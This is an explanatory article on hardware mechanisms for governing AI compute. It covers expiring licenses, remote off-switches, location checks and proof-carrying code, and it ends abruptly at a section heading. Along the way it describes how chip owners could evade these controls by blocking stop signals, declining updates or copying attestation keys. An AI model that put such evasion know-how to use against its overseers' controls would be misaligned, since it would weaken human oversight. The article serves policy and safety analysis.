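# Fail-closed AI chips, remote disablement and the 2025 dispute over kill switches

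## What does it mean for an AI chip to fail closed?

An AI accelerator is a computer chip specialized for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, mostly the multiplication of very large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 80 billion transistors, and developers train the most capable AI systems on clusters that can exceed 100,000 such chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end data-center accelerators made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and that their design and manufacture are concentrated in a few companies. This concentration interests people who want enforceable rules for AI development, because chips are physical objects that few factories can make, while anyone can copy software and data.

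An ordinary AI chip runs whatever its owner loads onto it, whereas a gating chip would run work only after a required check succeeds. The certifier is whoever issues the approval the chip needs. A gating chip fails closed if it stops or refuses work when the check fails or when nobody is available to complete it.

### What the chip checks

The simplest thing for a chip to check is a license, a digitally signed message that lets that particular chip run for a set time or amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues compare licenses to temporary passwords. Once the license runs out, the chip shuts down or drops to a reduced capacity until its operator obtains another. Intel already sells a similar scheme, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of their chips.

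A more ambitious check is on the program the chip is asked to run. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose processors that run only "proof-carrying code", meaning programs that come with a formal mathematical proof that running them will satisfy a stated specification. The proposal relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. For example, the proof checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of code. Writing the specification is harder. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, doubt that anyone can yet define many safety properties of advanced AI systems precisely enough for a chip to test them. Their own design, which seals a supervising processor into a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator, could enforce simpler rules. For example, the processor could keep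 signed records of how much computation has gone into a model and block training beyond a set total.

The chip could also be required to confirm its location. In the usual proposal, servers at known places send the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip returns a signed reply, and each server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be, and several servers together can narrow its location to a region. According to Petrie and colleagues, the result is typically accurate only to the level of a country. A slow reply is ambiguous because either distance or network congestion could have caused the delay. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then treat the chip as being in a restricted place, which would apply the fail-closed rule to ambiguous evidence. They also list false alarms, and the disruption these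 would cause to honest users, among the open problems.

Proposals differ widely on who the certifier should be. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) mentions domestic regulators and countries that belong to an international agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes license renewal as a "pause button" for governments or international bodies. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set its rules. The certifier's role also depends on the type of check. License and location checks repeatedly require a response from outside the chip. A chip that tests a proof against a specification stored on it needs no outside response at that moment, so losing its network connection would not by itself stop the work.

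Most of this technology does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms for readiness and placed hardware off-switches among ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It rated timing-based location checks in software as closer to use, needing engineering work but no fundamental research.

### Closed, open and in between

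Electric door locks involve the same choice. In a power cut, a lock that fails closed stays locked, and one that fails open releases. Neither is a malfunction, because the buyer chose the behavior in advance. Where the lock controls only entry, fail-closed locks are much more common, according to iDigHardware's *faqs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), a guide for the door trade. A fail-open lock would leave an outside door open to anyone whenever the power went off. For stairwells, iDigHardware's *fail safe vs fail secure when and where* (2012, since updated with newer rules) explains that the 2024 edition of the International Building Code requires fail-open electrified locks to unlock on a power failure, a fire alarm or a signal from emergency staff.

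A door lock can fail closed and keep strangers out without trapping anyone inside, because entry and exit are separate functions. The Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* points out that most locks let people out whichever way they fail. An AI chip has no similar separation, because the computation that a certifier wants to block runs on the same circuits as the computation that a hospital or a bank depends on.

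In graduated failure, a chip loses speed or functions in steps instead of stopping at once. A related, older engineering term is *fail soft*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines as the selective shutdown of affected, non-essential functions. Ansari describes a RAND design in which a chip with an expired license falls back to 1% of its computational performance. At that speed, a day's computation takes more than three months. This would effectively stop the training of a large model, though it might be enough to let an operator save files and shut down in an orderly way.

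The argument for failing closed is much older than AI chips. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, reads: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." By default, nobody has access, and the system lists the conditions that allow it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants permission will probably lock out a legitimate user, who complains and gets it fixed, whereas an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice for years.

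This is a good argument for files on a shared computer, where a wrongful refusal wastes an afternoon. It applies less well to accelerators, because a wrongful refusal could halt thousands of chips together, and quick detection helps little if the repair is slow. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized this kind of risk. Their list of security violations includes "unauthorized denial of use", with examples that range from crashing a system to firing a bullet into a computer, and they recommend the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Tegmark and Omohundro raise the same difficulty about hardware that disables itself when it detects tampering, because an attacker could trigger the mechanism on purpose to put the machine out of service.

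Some equipment fails open because people want it to keep working. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalog of software and hardware weaknesses, traces the practice to a wish to "fail functional" and save on administration and support. One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. When an attacker floods the switch's address table, some models keep the network running but lose this protection, sending every message to every machine, including the eavesdropper's. A gating chip that failed open would have the same flaw, and it would be easier to exploit, because an owner could escape the check just by unplugging the network cable.

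"Fail-safe" has opposite meanings in related fields. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default is to refuse access, which keeps intruders out. A fail-safe door lock releases when it fails so that people can escape, and a lock that stays shut is called "fail secure". NIST's definition of *fail safe* is closer to the door-lock meaning. It describes a way of shutting down that prevents damage to data, property and life, even though the failure might still compromise security. "Fail closed" and "fail open" describe only what the mechanism does, not who is safer as a result.

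### Signatures, nonces, secure boot and attestation

Nearly all the proposals assemble the same few tools from ordinary computer security.

A digital signature lets anyone check who issued a message and whether it has changed since. The issuer signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key that can verify signatures but not produce them. Petrie notes that this suits a gating chip well, because a chip that only verifies licenses can hold the public key alone, so a thief who takes it apart finds no secret to extract. The circuitry is also small, at roughly 9,000 logic gates for one widely used signature scheme. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved the message, but not that the approval was wise or that the person was authorized to use the key.

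Signatures alone would not stop an owner from reusing a valid license. The usual defense is a nonce, a long random number that the chip generates, sends with its license request and uses only once. The chip then accepts only a license signed for that number, so old licenses no longer work. Petrie calculates that with 128-bit numbers, the chance of a repeat stays negligible even after 36 trillion licenses. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which licenses carry serial numbers and the chip rejects any that are out of date, which requires memory that the owner cannot restore to an earlier state. A certifier could sign a batch of serial-numbered licenses in advance, but it cannot sign for a random number that the chip has not yet generated, so a chip that uses nonces needs a reachable certifier at every renewal.

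Secure boot protects the firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. Before the device starts, a small trusted component checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, and if the signature is wrong, the device does not start. Without secure boot, the owner of a gating chip whose license check ran in firmware could load an altered version without the check. The H100 already has secure boot, with keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. Many personal computers also fail closed in this way, checking their firmware each time they start. Secure boot relies only on components inside the machine, but a license check also depends on an outside party, and if that party does not respond, the effect is the same as if it had refused the license.

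Attestation sends information the other way, from the chip to a distant observer, in a signed report of the chip's identity and the firmware it is running. The H100 can produce such reports, and a cloud customer can use them to confirm that a rented machine is genuine and unaltered. For this, the chip does have to hold a secret, its own private key. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner who read out that key could load it onto a second chip elsewhere, which could then answer location checks as if it were the first. Attestation gives the certifier grounds for a decision, but some other mechanism has to carry it out.

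### Five things that people call a kill switch

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain alleged vulnerability and backdoor risks in its H20 accelerator. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors. In the argument that followed, people used "kill switch" loosely for any means of remote disablement, and sometimes for tools that cannot disable anything. The term covered at least five different things.

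| Mechanism | Can it stop the chip? | Who controls it? | Does the owner know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden backdoor | Yes, if its builder designed it for that; some backdoors only leak data | Whoever planted it, and anyone who later finds out how to use it | No |
| Disclosed stop signal | Yes, if the signal reaches the chip | Whoever holds the key that signs the signal | Yes |
| Expiring license | Yes, when no renewal arrives | The certifier | Yes |
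| Location verification | Not by itself; yes, if the chip refuses work without a confirmed location | Whoever runs the timing servers, and whoever sets the rule for a failed check | Yes, if the seller discloses it |
| Monitoring software that the owner installs | Not if it only reports | The owner, who can remove it; the supplier writes it and may receive the data | Yes |

Location verification is the hardest of these to classify because it depends on what the chip does when verification fails. A chip that reports its position and keeps running regardless is a tracking device. If it must stop when it cannot confirm its position, a rule Ansari calls "region locking", the same timing servers can be used to switch it off. Petrie and colleagues explain that if the messages identify the chip that sent them, the operator of the servers can shut down a particular chip by not answering it. They suggest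 anonymous messages, or servers run by several states, as partial remedies.

The last column also needs some care, because an owner may know that a chip has a license check and still be unable to confirm that the check does only what the seller describes. Under open design, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, protection should rest on secret keys and never on a secret mechanism, partly so that a skeptical user can examine the system before relying on it. Petrie and colleagues likewise want their supervising processor to be fully open source, because rival states would have to trust it.

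## Why do off-switch designs use expiring licenses instead of a stop signal?

The published off-switch designs use expiring licenses because the owner of a chip can block a stop signal. A disclosed stop signal would also let a certifier turn a chip off openly and remotely, and it would require almost no work until someone sent it. With a license, the owner has to keep obtaining permission and the certifier has to keep issuing it.

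Petrie and colleagues argue in a footnote that withholding permission is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip and can block any order to stop. Petrie gives a similar reason for building a dead-man's switch, which stops a machine unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. The chips may be in unknown places, behind shielding and without an internet connection, so an "off" signal might not reach them.

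Cryptography does not solve this problem because a digital signature prevents the owner from forging a message from the certifier, but not from discarding a genuine one. The owner can therefore always block messages from reaching the chip. Doing so lets the owner run the chip forever if it is designed to keep working without messages, but guarantees a shutdown if it is designed to stop without them.

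A designer could make the chip check for a stop order, say once a day, but the chip would then need a rule for days when no reply came. If it kept running, the owner could block the replies. If it shut down, each reply of "no stop order" would in effect be a license that expired at the next check.

The idea predates the designs that now use it. In 2022 the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed in *Crypto-fed Computation* that powerful chips should need a steady stream of cryptographic keys, and should run at a small fraction of their capability, or not at all, when the stream ended. Tegmark and Omohundro adopted this in 2023 and called it a "crypto drip". In their version, a regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut down every system that depended on them by halting the supply.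 Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to laboratory bacteria that die if they escape because they were bred to need a rare chemical.

### Hostile owners and cooperative ones

The argument assumes that the chip's owner wants to defeat the certifier, and some owners would. In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, US Representative Bill Foster calls for a licensing mechanism that would make a chip stop working once it is found to have been smuggled. CNAS (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives a similar example of a use for licenses, in which an owner turns out to have acquired a chip in breach of an export control agreement. A smuggler would want to block a stop signal and probably keeps the chips off the open internet anyway.

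The case for expiring licenses is much weaker when the chips' owner is cooperative. A large cloud company with a business to protect would probably obey a stop order, and could do so faster than a license would expire. Cloud providers already suspend customers who break their rules, which Ansari counts as an enforcement tool. If the company refused, the authorities would know where its data centers were, and Petrie describes direct physical control as the most straightforward way to govern them. Petrie and colleagues accept that simpler methods could make their own hardware unnecessary if the states involved trusted one another enough. They also describe a version that only produces verifiable records and cannot stop anything.

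Defenders of licensing could reply that nobody knows, when a chip is sold, which owners will stay cooperative. Thieves steal chips, companies resell them and friendly governments turn hostile, and a chip cannot detect that its new owner is hostile. A lock meant to stop a future thief therefore has to restrict the honest buyer too. That seems right, but it means the many owners who would have obeyed a stop order bear the inconvenience and some of the risks of licensing so that the certifier can stop the few who would not. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many chips end up with uncooperative owners and how much harm those chips could do, neither of which can be determined from the fact that stop signals can be blocked.

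Withholding permission is also slow. A certifier cannot recall a license that a chip already holds, because the owner could block the recall as easily as a stop signal. The certifier has to wait for the remaining allowance to run out, whereas a stop signal could work in seconds if the owner let it through. A design could include both, with the signal for speed and the license for owners who ignore it.

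### A lock in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposed a minimal licensing scheme, designed so that a manufacturer could deliver it within about a year as a firmware update, including to chips already sold. CNAS and the research organization RAND had described this approach, known as "offline licensing", in more general terms. The chip checks the license itself, and the license can arrive by any route. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mentions physical delivery as one option for machines without a permanent connection.

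A license in this design is a small file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity of the chip it is for, and a serial number. The regulator signs the file. The chip then works through a short loop:

1. When it starts, and after secure boot has approved its firmware, the chip looks in its memory for a license it has not used.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that the serial number is higher than that of any license used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
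3. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, asks for one and refuses to compute anything.
4. If a license passes, the chip records its serial number as used, adds the allowance to a usage meter and runs normally.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track time more closely than other measures of use. The sample license in the paper allows 10^15 cycles. For a chip running at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, that comes to

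10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

At 1 GHz the same license would last 11.6 days. A chip in constant use at the higher speed would need about 54 licenses a year.

The license has no expiration date and runs out only through use, so a spare stored in the chip's memory stays fully usable until it is needed. Petrie suggests storing several so that honest users avoid needless interruptions, but each spare lets the chip run longer after a regulator decides to stop it. One remedy in the paper is for regulators to ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they grant more.

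Switching the chip off wastes the rest of the current license. To save the unused part, the chip would need rewritable memory that the owner could not alter from outside, and Petrie does not assume that it has any. A chip that restarted every morning would use up a 6.8-day license each day.

Petrie proposes recording used licenses in spare one-time fuses, tiny elements that a chip can change only once, and guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used up one fuse, five years of 6.8-day licenses would take about 270. A chip with 100 spare fuses would need licenses of at least 18 days to last as long, and a certifier who wanted to stop it might have to wait that long. The number of spare fuses, which is unpublished, could thus limit how quickly the switch works. As an alternative, the paper suggests that the chip send out a nonce, a random number it uses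 only once, each time it starts. This requires no record of used licenses, but it does require a reply.

The manufacturer also has some control in this scheme because it signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. It could in principle issue a version with a different key or no lock at all. Petrie would keep manufacturers out of licensing decisions, since they might fear bad publicity from refusing a customer, but would let them distribute the licenses from their existing servers.

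The scheme is also weaker for chips already sold, because the lock would arrive as an update, which an owner can decline as easily as block a stop signal. Petrie suggests legal and commercial ways around this. A government could compel the update where it has the power to do so, or an owner might have to install it to keep a warranty or remain eligible for future purchases. These measures would work on a company that expects to buy more chips, but would have little effect on a smuggler.

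Petrie acknowledges that someone who has the chip and expensive equipment might defeat a firmware-based lock, although doing so reliably across thousands of chips would be difficult.

### Thousands of locks in the silicon

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to make that much harder. The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, scattered among the ordinary ones, instead of a single lock in firmware. Each block would do a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would stop when its authorization ran out. Because a fault in any part of the chip corrupts the whole computation, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once.

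Each block has its own allowance, which is zero when the power comes on, rises by a set amount when the block accepts a valid license, and falls by one with each operation. The block halts whenever its allowance is zero.

Starting from zero makes the chip more dependent on its certifier than the firmware version was. A 2024-type chip could restart without outside help if it had a spare license in memory. The main 2025 design relies on nonces, so a stored license is useless. After a power cut, every chip in a data center would need new licenses before it could do any work, so the speed of renewal would matter. Petrie also sketches a variant that replaces the nonce with a permanent counter, which would need about 2,000 one-time memory bits in each block for daily licenses over five years.

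The circuitry would take up little room. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Expiring licenses would have to be issued in very large numbers. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a thousand blocks on each chip and two licenses per block per day, so a million chips would need two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could not review each one, so software would have to sign them automatically for every chip on an approved list, and officials would decide which chips stay on the list. Each chip would also have to send out roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces at each renewal, which Petrie expects could worry operators who keep their data centers disconnected from outside networks to prevent leaks.

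The design's stated goal is to prevent a well-funded private group, with a budget of perhaps a billion dollars, from secretly unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a government that has the chips and does not mind being discovered is more ambitious. For that, Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block so that no single weakness would defeat them all. More blocks also mean more places where a manufacturing or design fault could stop a legitimate user.

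### Licenses for particular actions, and for new rules

In the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees proposed by Petrie and colleagues, the supervising processor could require an "operating license" only for certain actions, such as a very large training run. A developer might receive the license after passing an audit, or might need separate approval for each run. Requiring a license for any use of the chip would amount to a remote off-switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest softening this by always allowing a basic set of safe workloads.

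Licenses differ from rules that the processor enforces automatically. A rule, such as a cap on the computation used to train one model, would generally be the same for everyone, so whoever wrote it could not easily single out one company. A certifier, however, can refuse a license because of something the chip could never detect, such as the owner breaking an export law. That discretion would also let a certifier refuse for a bad reason.

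Automatic rules do not remove the need for licenses, however, because rules change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers what happens when the authorities publish a new rule as a signed update. If the chip only produces evidence, updates can be voluntary, since each signed report identifies the set of rules it refers to and a reader can check whether that set is current. If the chip is supposed to enforce the rules, the owner can avoid the new rule by not installing the update.

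Petrie and Aarne propose making the chip depend on periodic licenses, each specifying the lowest version of the rules it will work with. An owner who ignores an update can then use the chip only until the current license expires. With three-month licenses, a new rule could take up to three months to reach an unwilling owner. Shorter licenses would speed this up but burden operators more. For data centers that must not leak information, they suggest delivering licenses through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction.

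### Does a proof remove the need for a certifier?

A chip that required a mathematical proof instead of a license would seem to avoid these problems, because it could check the proof without an outside reply.

Isenberg and Wehrheim (2014), in *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3*, tested this kind of checking on circuits of the sort that users load into reconfigurable chips, whose wiring they can change after purchase. The user orders a circuit from a supplier without fully trusting the supplier, and the two agree on a safety property. The supplier delivers the circuit with a proof, which is a logical formula F that describes a set of states the circuit can be in. The user's software checks three things:

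- every state in which the circuit can start satisfies F;
- a single step from any state that satisfies F leads to another state that satisfies F;
- every state that satisfies F has the safety property.

If all three hold, the circuit can never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs, by the same reasoning as a proof by induction. The check does not depend on how the supplier found F. If someone alters the circuit or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered version is still safe.

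For a circuit that multiplies 128-bit numbers, finding the proof took about 20.5 hours (73,910 seconds) and checking it took 0.17 seconds. Checking was faster in every reported test, but the advantage was much smaller for some circuits and not always enough to matter. On one standard benchmark, finding the proof took 2.92 seconds and checking it took 1.11 seconds. These circuits are also tiny compared with an AI training program. The multiplier proofs showed that a circuit gives the same results as a reference design, but no reference design exists for a "safe" AI system.

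In Isenberg and Wehrheim's scheme, the user still has to trust the checking software and choose the right property. That is reasonable when the check protects the user, but in a gating chip the check is there to restrain the person who loads the program. Someone else, a certifier, therefore has to choose the property, install it together with the checker, and prevent the owner from changing either, though the certifier may act only once, at the factory.

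How much further involvement the certifier needs depends mainly on whether the rules can change:

| What the chip needs from a certifier | Chip that requires a license | Chip that requires a proof, with permanent rules | Chip that requires a proof, with changeable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | A trusted public key | The rules and a proof checker | The rules, a proof checker and a trusted public key |
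| To start a new program | Nothing, if the license covers general use | Nothing | Nothing |
| To keep running | Regular renewals | Nothing | Nothing, unless updates are compulsory |
| To forbid something it used to allow | The certifier withholds the next license | Not possible | An update that the owner cannot ignore |

Permanent rules would give the owner the most independence, but nobody could correct a mistake in them. Tegmark and Omohundro expect rules to change, and propose "provable meta-contracts" to govern how, for example by setting out a voting procedure. But the owner would still control whether the result of a vote reached the chip. Owners would install an update that allowed more, but they could discard one that forbade a program the chip had previously accepted, which would in effect be a stop signal for that program. A proof can therefore replace the certifier's everyday permission,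 but it does not let anyone withdraw permission from an unwilling owner. The remedy would be an expiring license, which Petrie and Aarne propose for ignored updates.

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest programs with a built-in expiry date, which the hardware would compare with its own clock, so that permission would lapse without any message. But someone has to choose the date in advance, so it would not help if people discovered a danger a week after the program started. Tegmark and Omohundro list the crypto drip and a token-based kill switch as applications alongside the proofs, which suggests they see a use for both.

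The flexible-guarantee project began with a similar hope of doing without an outside authority. David Dalrymple, who coauthored the 2025 overview, originally envisioned that each chip would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, without reporting to anyone, and that no authority would need to know its location. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, for example. Nobody could reasonably trust a new, untested device to be flawless either, so inspectors would need to visit, which requires a register of owners and locations. The plan also depended on ruling out abusive updates in advance. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language, then get the firmware layer that enforced those definitions right the first time, because nobody could update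 it later.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Many of the components already exist. According to Petrie, Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has the essential features for the 2024 scheme, including protection against reinstalling older firmware, but does not specify how much secure memory is free to record licenses. The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and power, according to the RAND work that Ansari summarizes. Ansari considers them a weak basis for enforcement against a hostile owner, since engineers designed them for debugging. The limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021 are a partial commercial precedent. Petrie thought a license lock would probably be simpler than those limits, because it does not have to recognize what kind of work the chip is doing.

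In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept for the complete lock would take about three months and a sturdier version six. Two years later, Ansari's survey still listed off-switches as having no working prototype, and it gave remote disablement and built-in metering of computation the same rating. The reason may be a lack of willingness more than technical difficulty. Secure boot prevents outsiders from installing their own lock on an H100, and Petrie and Aarne expect that any such project would need substantial help from the chip's designers. Ansari does rate licensing that builds on existing commercial security features as achievable in the near term, and gives the harsher rating only to versions that must withstand a government that has physical possession of the chips.

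The 2025 security blocks have been designed but not built, although engineers have already published compact circuits for their two main parts, the signature checker and the random number generator. The flexible-guarantee system is also mostly a plan. Petrie and Aarne set out a research program costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for individual parts range from 2–10 person-years for a tamper-evident enclosure to 10–40 for an open-source supervising processor. They think the part that would automatically check what a program is doing needs significant research before it could be deployed. Isenberg and Wehrheim ran their proof checker as ordinary software, and the accelerator that would run only proven programs remains a proposal.

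A lock built into the silicon would also need years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in December 2026, chips without the lock would remain useful for that work until between mid-2030 and late 2034, or longer if growth in the total stock of computing power slowed.

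## What should a chip do when a check fails or the certifier is offline?

When a gating chip fails to get approval, the best response depends on the reason. A forged license calls for a different response from a network fault, and neither justifies destroying the hardware. The choice is difficult when the chip receives no renewal, because it cannot detect whether the certifier is offline, has refused, or has sent a reply that the owner blocked. If the designer lets the chip keep running for a while so that honest owners can work through an outage, dishonest owners can ignore a refusal for just as long.

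### Telling the failures apart

Six situations are worth separating, because each has its own innocent and hostile causes:

| What the chip detects | Innocent cause | Hostile cause | Response that seems best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program's proof fails | A bug in the proof, or a safe program that nobody has managed to prove safe | An attempt to run forbidden work | Refuse that program and keep running others |
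| A license is malformed or has a bad signature | A corrupted file | A forgery | Discard it, ask for another and run until the current license ends |
| The license is running out and nobody answers | A fault at the certifier or on the network | The owner is blocking a refusal | Save the running job, then slow down or allow only basic tasks, and halt later |
| A signed revocation arrives | The certifier has made a mistake | The owner has broken the rules, or a thief has the certifier's key | Save the running job, then halt |
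| The clock or the license record is lost | A power cut or a flat battery | An attempt to reuse an old license | Refuse new work until a fresh license arrives |
| A tamper sensor goes off | A faulty sensor or a failed fan | Someone is opening the enclosure | Delete secret keys and halt at once; disable permanently only if the lock itself is at risk |

A failed proof is evidence about only one program, so the chip can refuse that program and keep running everything else. How much work is lost depends on when the failure is found. Petrie and Aarne describe a system in which developers declare their computations to the supervising processor. If a developer declares the whole computation in advance, the processor can refuse it before any work begins. If the developer declares each operation as it happens, the processor might check the record only occasionally, such as when the system saves a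 snapshot of the model. A refusal could then waste all the work done since the previous snapshot.

False alarms are more likely when the check relies on circumstantial signs, such as power consumption or the pattern of communication between chips. A developer who has done nothing wrong might not want to reveal a secret project to prove it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead write a minimal example, a different, permitted program that sets off the same false alarm.

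A malformed license is even weaker evidence. If a chip halted whenever it received one, anyone who could send it data could shut it down. A chip should halt promptly when it receives a genuine revocation, because only someone with the certifier's key could have signed it. But an owner can block a revocation like any other stop signal, so revocation works mainly when owners cooperate.

Clock errors already cause license failures in commercial systems. Nvidia's virtual-GPU software divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines, each of which needs a license from a server. According to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026), a machine cannot get a license if its clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes, and a common cause is a missed daylight saving change. Nvidia lists the problem as "Not a bug" because the refusal is a deliberate guard against clocks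 that go backward.

Petrie designed the security blocks to restart with the license at zero whenever a power cut erases their memory. If they restarted with a full license, an owner could renew it by switching the chip off and on.

Whatever the cause, an instant stop wastes work that a short delay could save. Waiting for the current job to finish could delay the stop for months if the job is a large training run, or indefinitely if it is a server that answers users' questions. A fixed period for saving, perhaps an hour, would protect the work with little disadvantage to the certifier. That period should begin before the license runs out, because some of Petrie's security blocks may route data, and once they halt, the operator might no longer be able to copy results off the chip.

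### When nobody answers

Web browsers had to handle a certifier that didn't reply long before anyone proposed gating chips. A secure website presents a certificate, in which an organization called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. For years, many browsers checked for revocation by querying the authority's server, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), and loaded the page anyway if no reply came.

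Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared this in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Someone who can impersonate a website can usually intercept the victim's traffic, and so can block the query. Firefox has long had a setting that enforces the check, but Mozilla leaves it off by default. With it on, a fault at one authority's server could cut users off from many of the sites it vouches for.

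Browser makers have mostly avoided the dilemma by no longer checking online, at the moment of connection, whether a certificate has been revoked. Chrome dropped routine online checks in 2012 and downloads lists of revoked certificates in advance. Firefox adopted a similar method in 2025, with much fuller lists. Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules, voted to reduce the maximum in steps from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit authority, closed its OCSP service in August 2025 and offers certificates that last about six days.

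A hostile owner of a gating chip would refuse to download such lists. Short lifetimes would still work, and they are effectively the same solution as expiring licenses.

Nvidia's data-center GPUs enforce a check in their confidential-computing mode, which protects a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the machine. A GPU that starts in this mode accepts no computing jobs until software in the customer's virtual machine marks it as ready. Nvidia's attestation tool normally marks it as ready after verifying the GPU's signed report, and leaves it idle if verification fails. The check fails closed, but the customer can override it by marking the GPU as ready by hand, which a gating chip could not allow.

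### How long should a chip run without an answer?

Suppose a license lasts for a time V and the chip renews it at intervals of r, with each new license replacing the old one instead of adding to it. The time left on the license falls from V just after a renewal to V − r just before the next. An outage could begin at any point in that cycle, so the chip is certain to keep running only through outages of up to V − r. The certifier stops a chip by no longer renewing its license, so a decision to stop it takes effect between V − r and V later.

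| | V = 7 days, r = 1 day | V = 24 hours, r = 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Longest outage the chip is sure to survive | 6 days | 12 hours |
| Time for a decision to stop it to take effect | 6 to 7 days | 12 to 24 hours |
| Renewals per year | 365 | 730 |
| Longest outage it is sure to survive with three spare licenses | 27 days | 3.5 days |
| Time to stop it with three spare licenses | 27 to 28 days | 3.5 to 4 days |

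The longest outage a chip is guaranteed to survive, V − r, is always shorter than V, the longest the certifier may need to stop the chip. For example, a certifier that wants to be able to stop any chip within 24 hours cannot also promise owners that their chips will keep running through a three-day outage.

Renewing more often helps the owner but not the certifier. With V = 24 hours and r = 1 hour, the chip can run for at least 23 hours without an answer, and a decision to stop it takes effect after 23 to 24 hours instead of 12 to 24. To stop chips sooner, the certifier has to shorten V.

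How short V should be depends on what the certifier is trying to prevent. For smuggled chips, a seven-day delay is about 0.4% of a five-year working life, which seems acceptable in exchange for six days of protection against outages. If an AI system has just turned out to be dangerous, even 24 hours could be far too long.

Each spare license in the chip's memory adds V to both the outage the chip can survive and the time needed to stop the chip. Petrie's 2025 design, unlike the firmware version, doesn't allow spares, but permission could still build up because each block adds a new license to whatever remains of the old one. If the certifier issued a seven-day license every day, the chip would gain a net six days of permission per day and have 30 × 7 − 29 = 181 days left just after its 30th renewal. To prevent this, the certifier could grant only as much permission as the chip had used, or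 the designer could cap the total.

The formula also assumes that the chip stays switched on. With the 2025 blocks, a power cut during a network outage would end the chip's work early, no matter how much of its license remained. For network failures, Petrie suggests licenses that last days, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as a backup. A courier would have to take the chips' new nonces to the certifier and bring the licenses back.

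A more reliable certifier would reduce the need for long licenses. Customers of Nvidia's virtual-GPU software can run license servers in their own data centers, in clusters of up to nine, so that another server takes over if the active one fails. These servers need no connection to Nvidia. But the file that authorizes a server is valid for three years, so a customer who never reconnected could presumably keep issuing licenses for that long. Nvidia can accept this risk because it is protecting its revenue and can also sue. If the certifier of a gating chip placed servers on the owner's premises, it would give up most of its ability to stop the chip quickly.

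Long licenses can also shut out honest users when many machines share a limited supply. Nvidia (2025) warns that a virtual machine that shuts down improperly can keep its license for seven days, during which no other machine can use it. In test environments that constantly create and discard machines, the supply can run out. Nvidia advises shortening the license period.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

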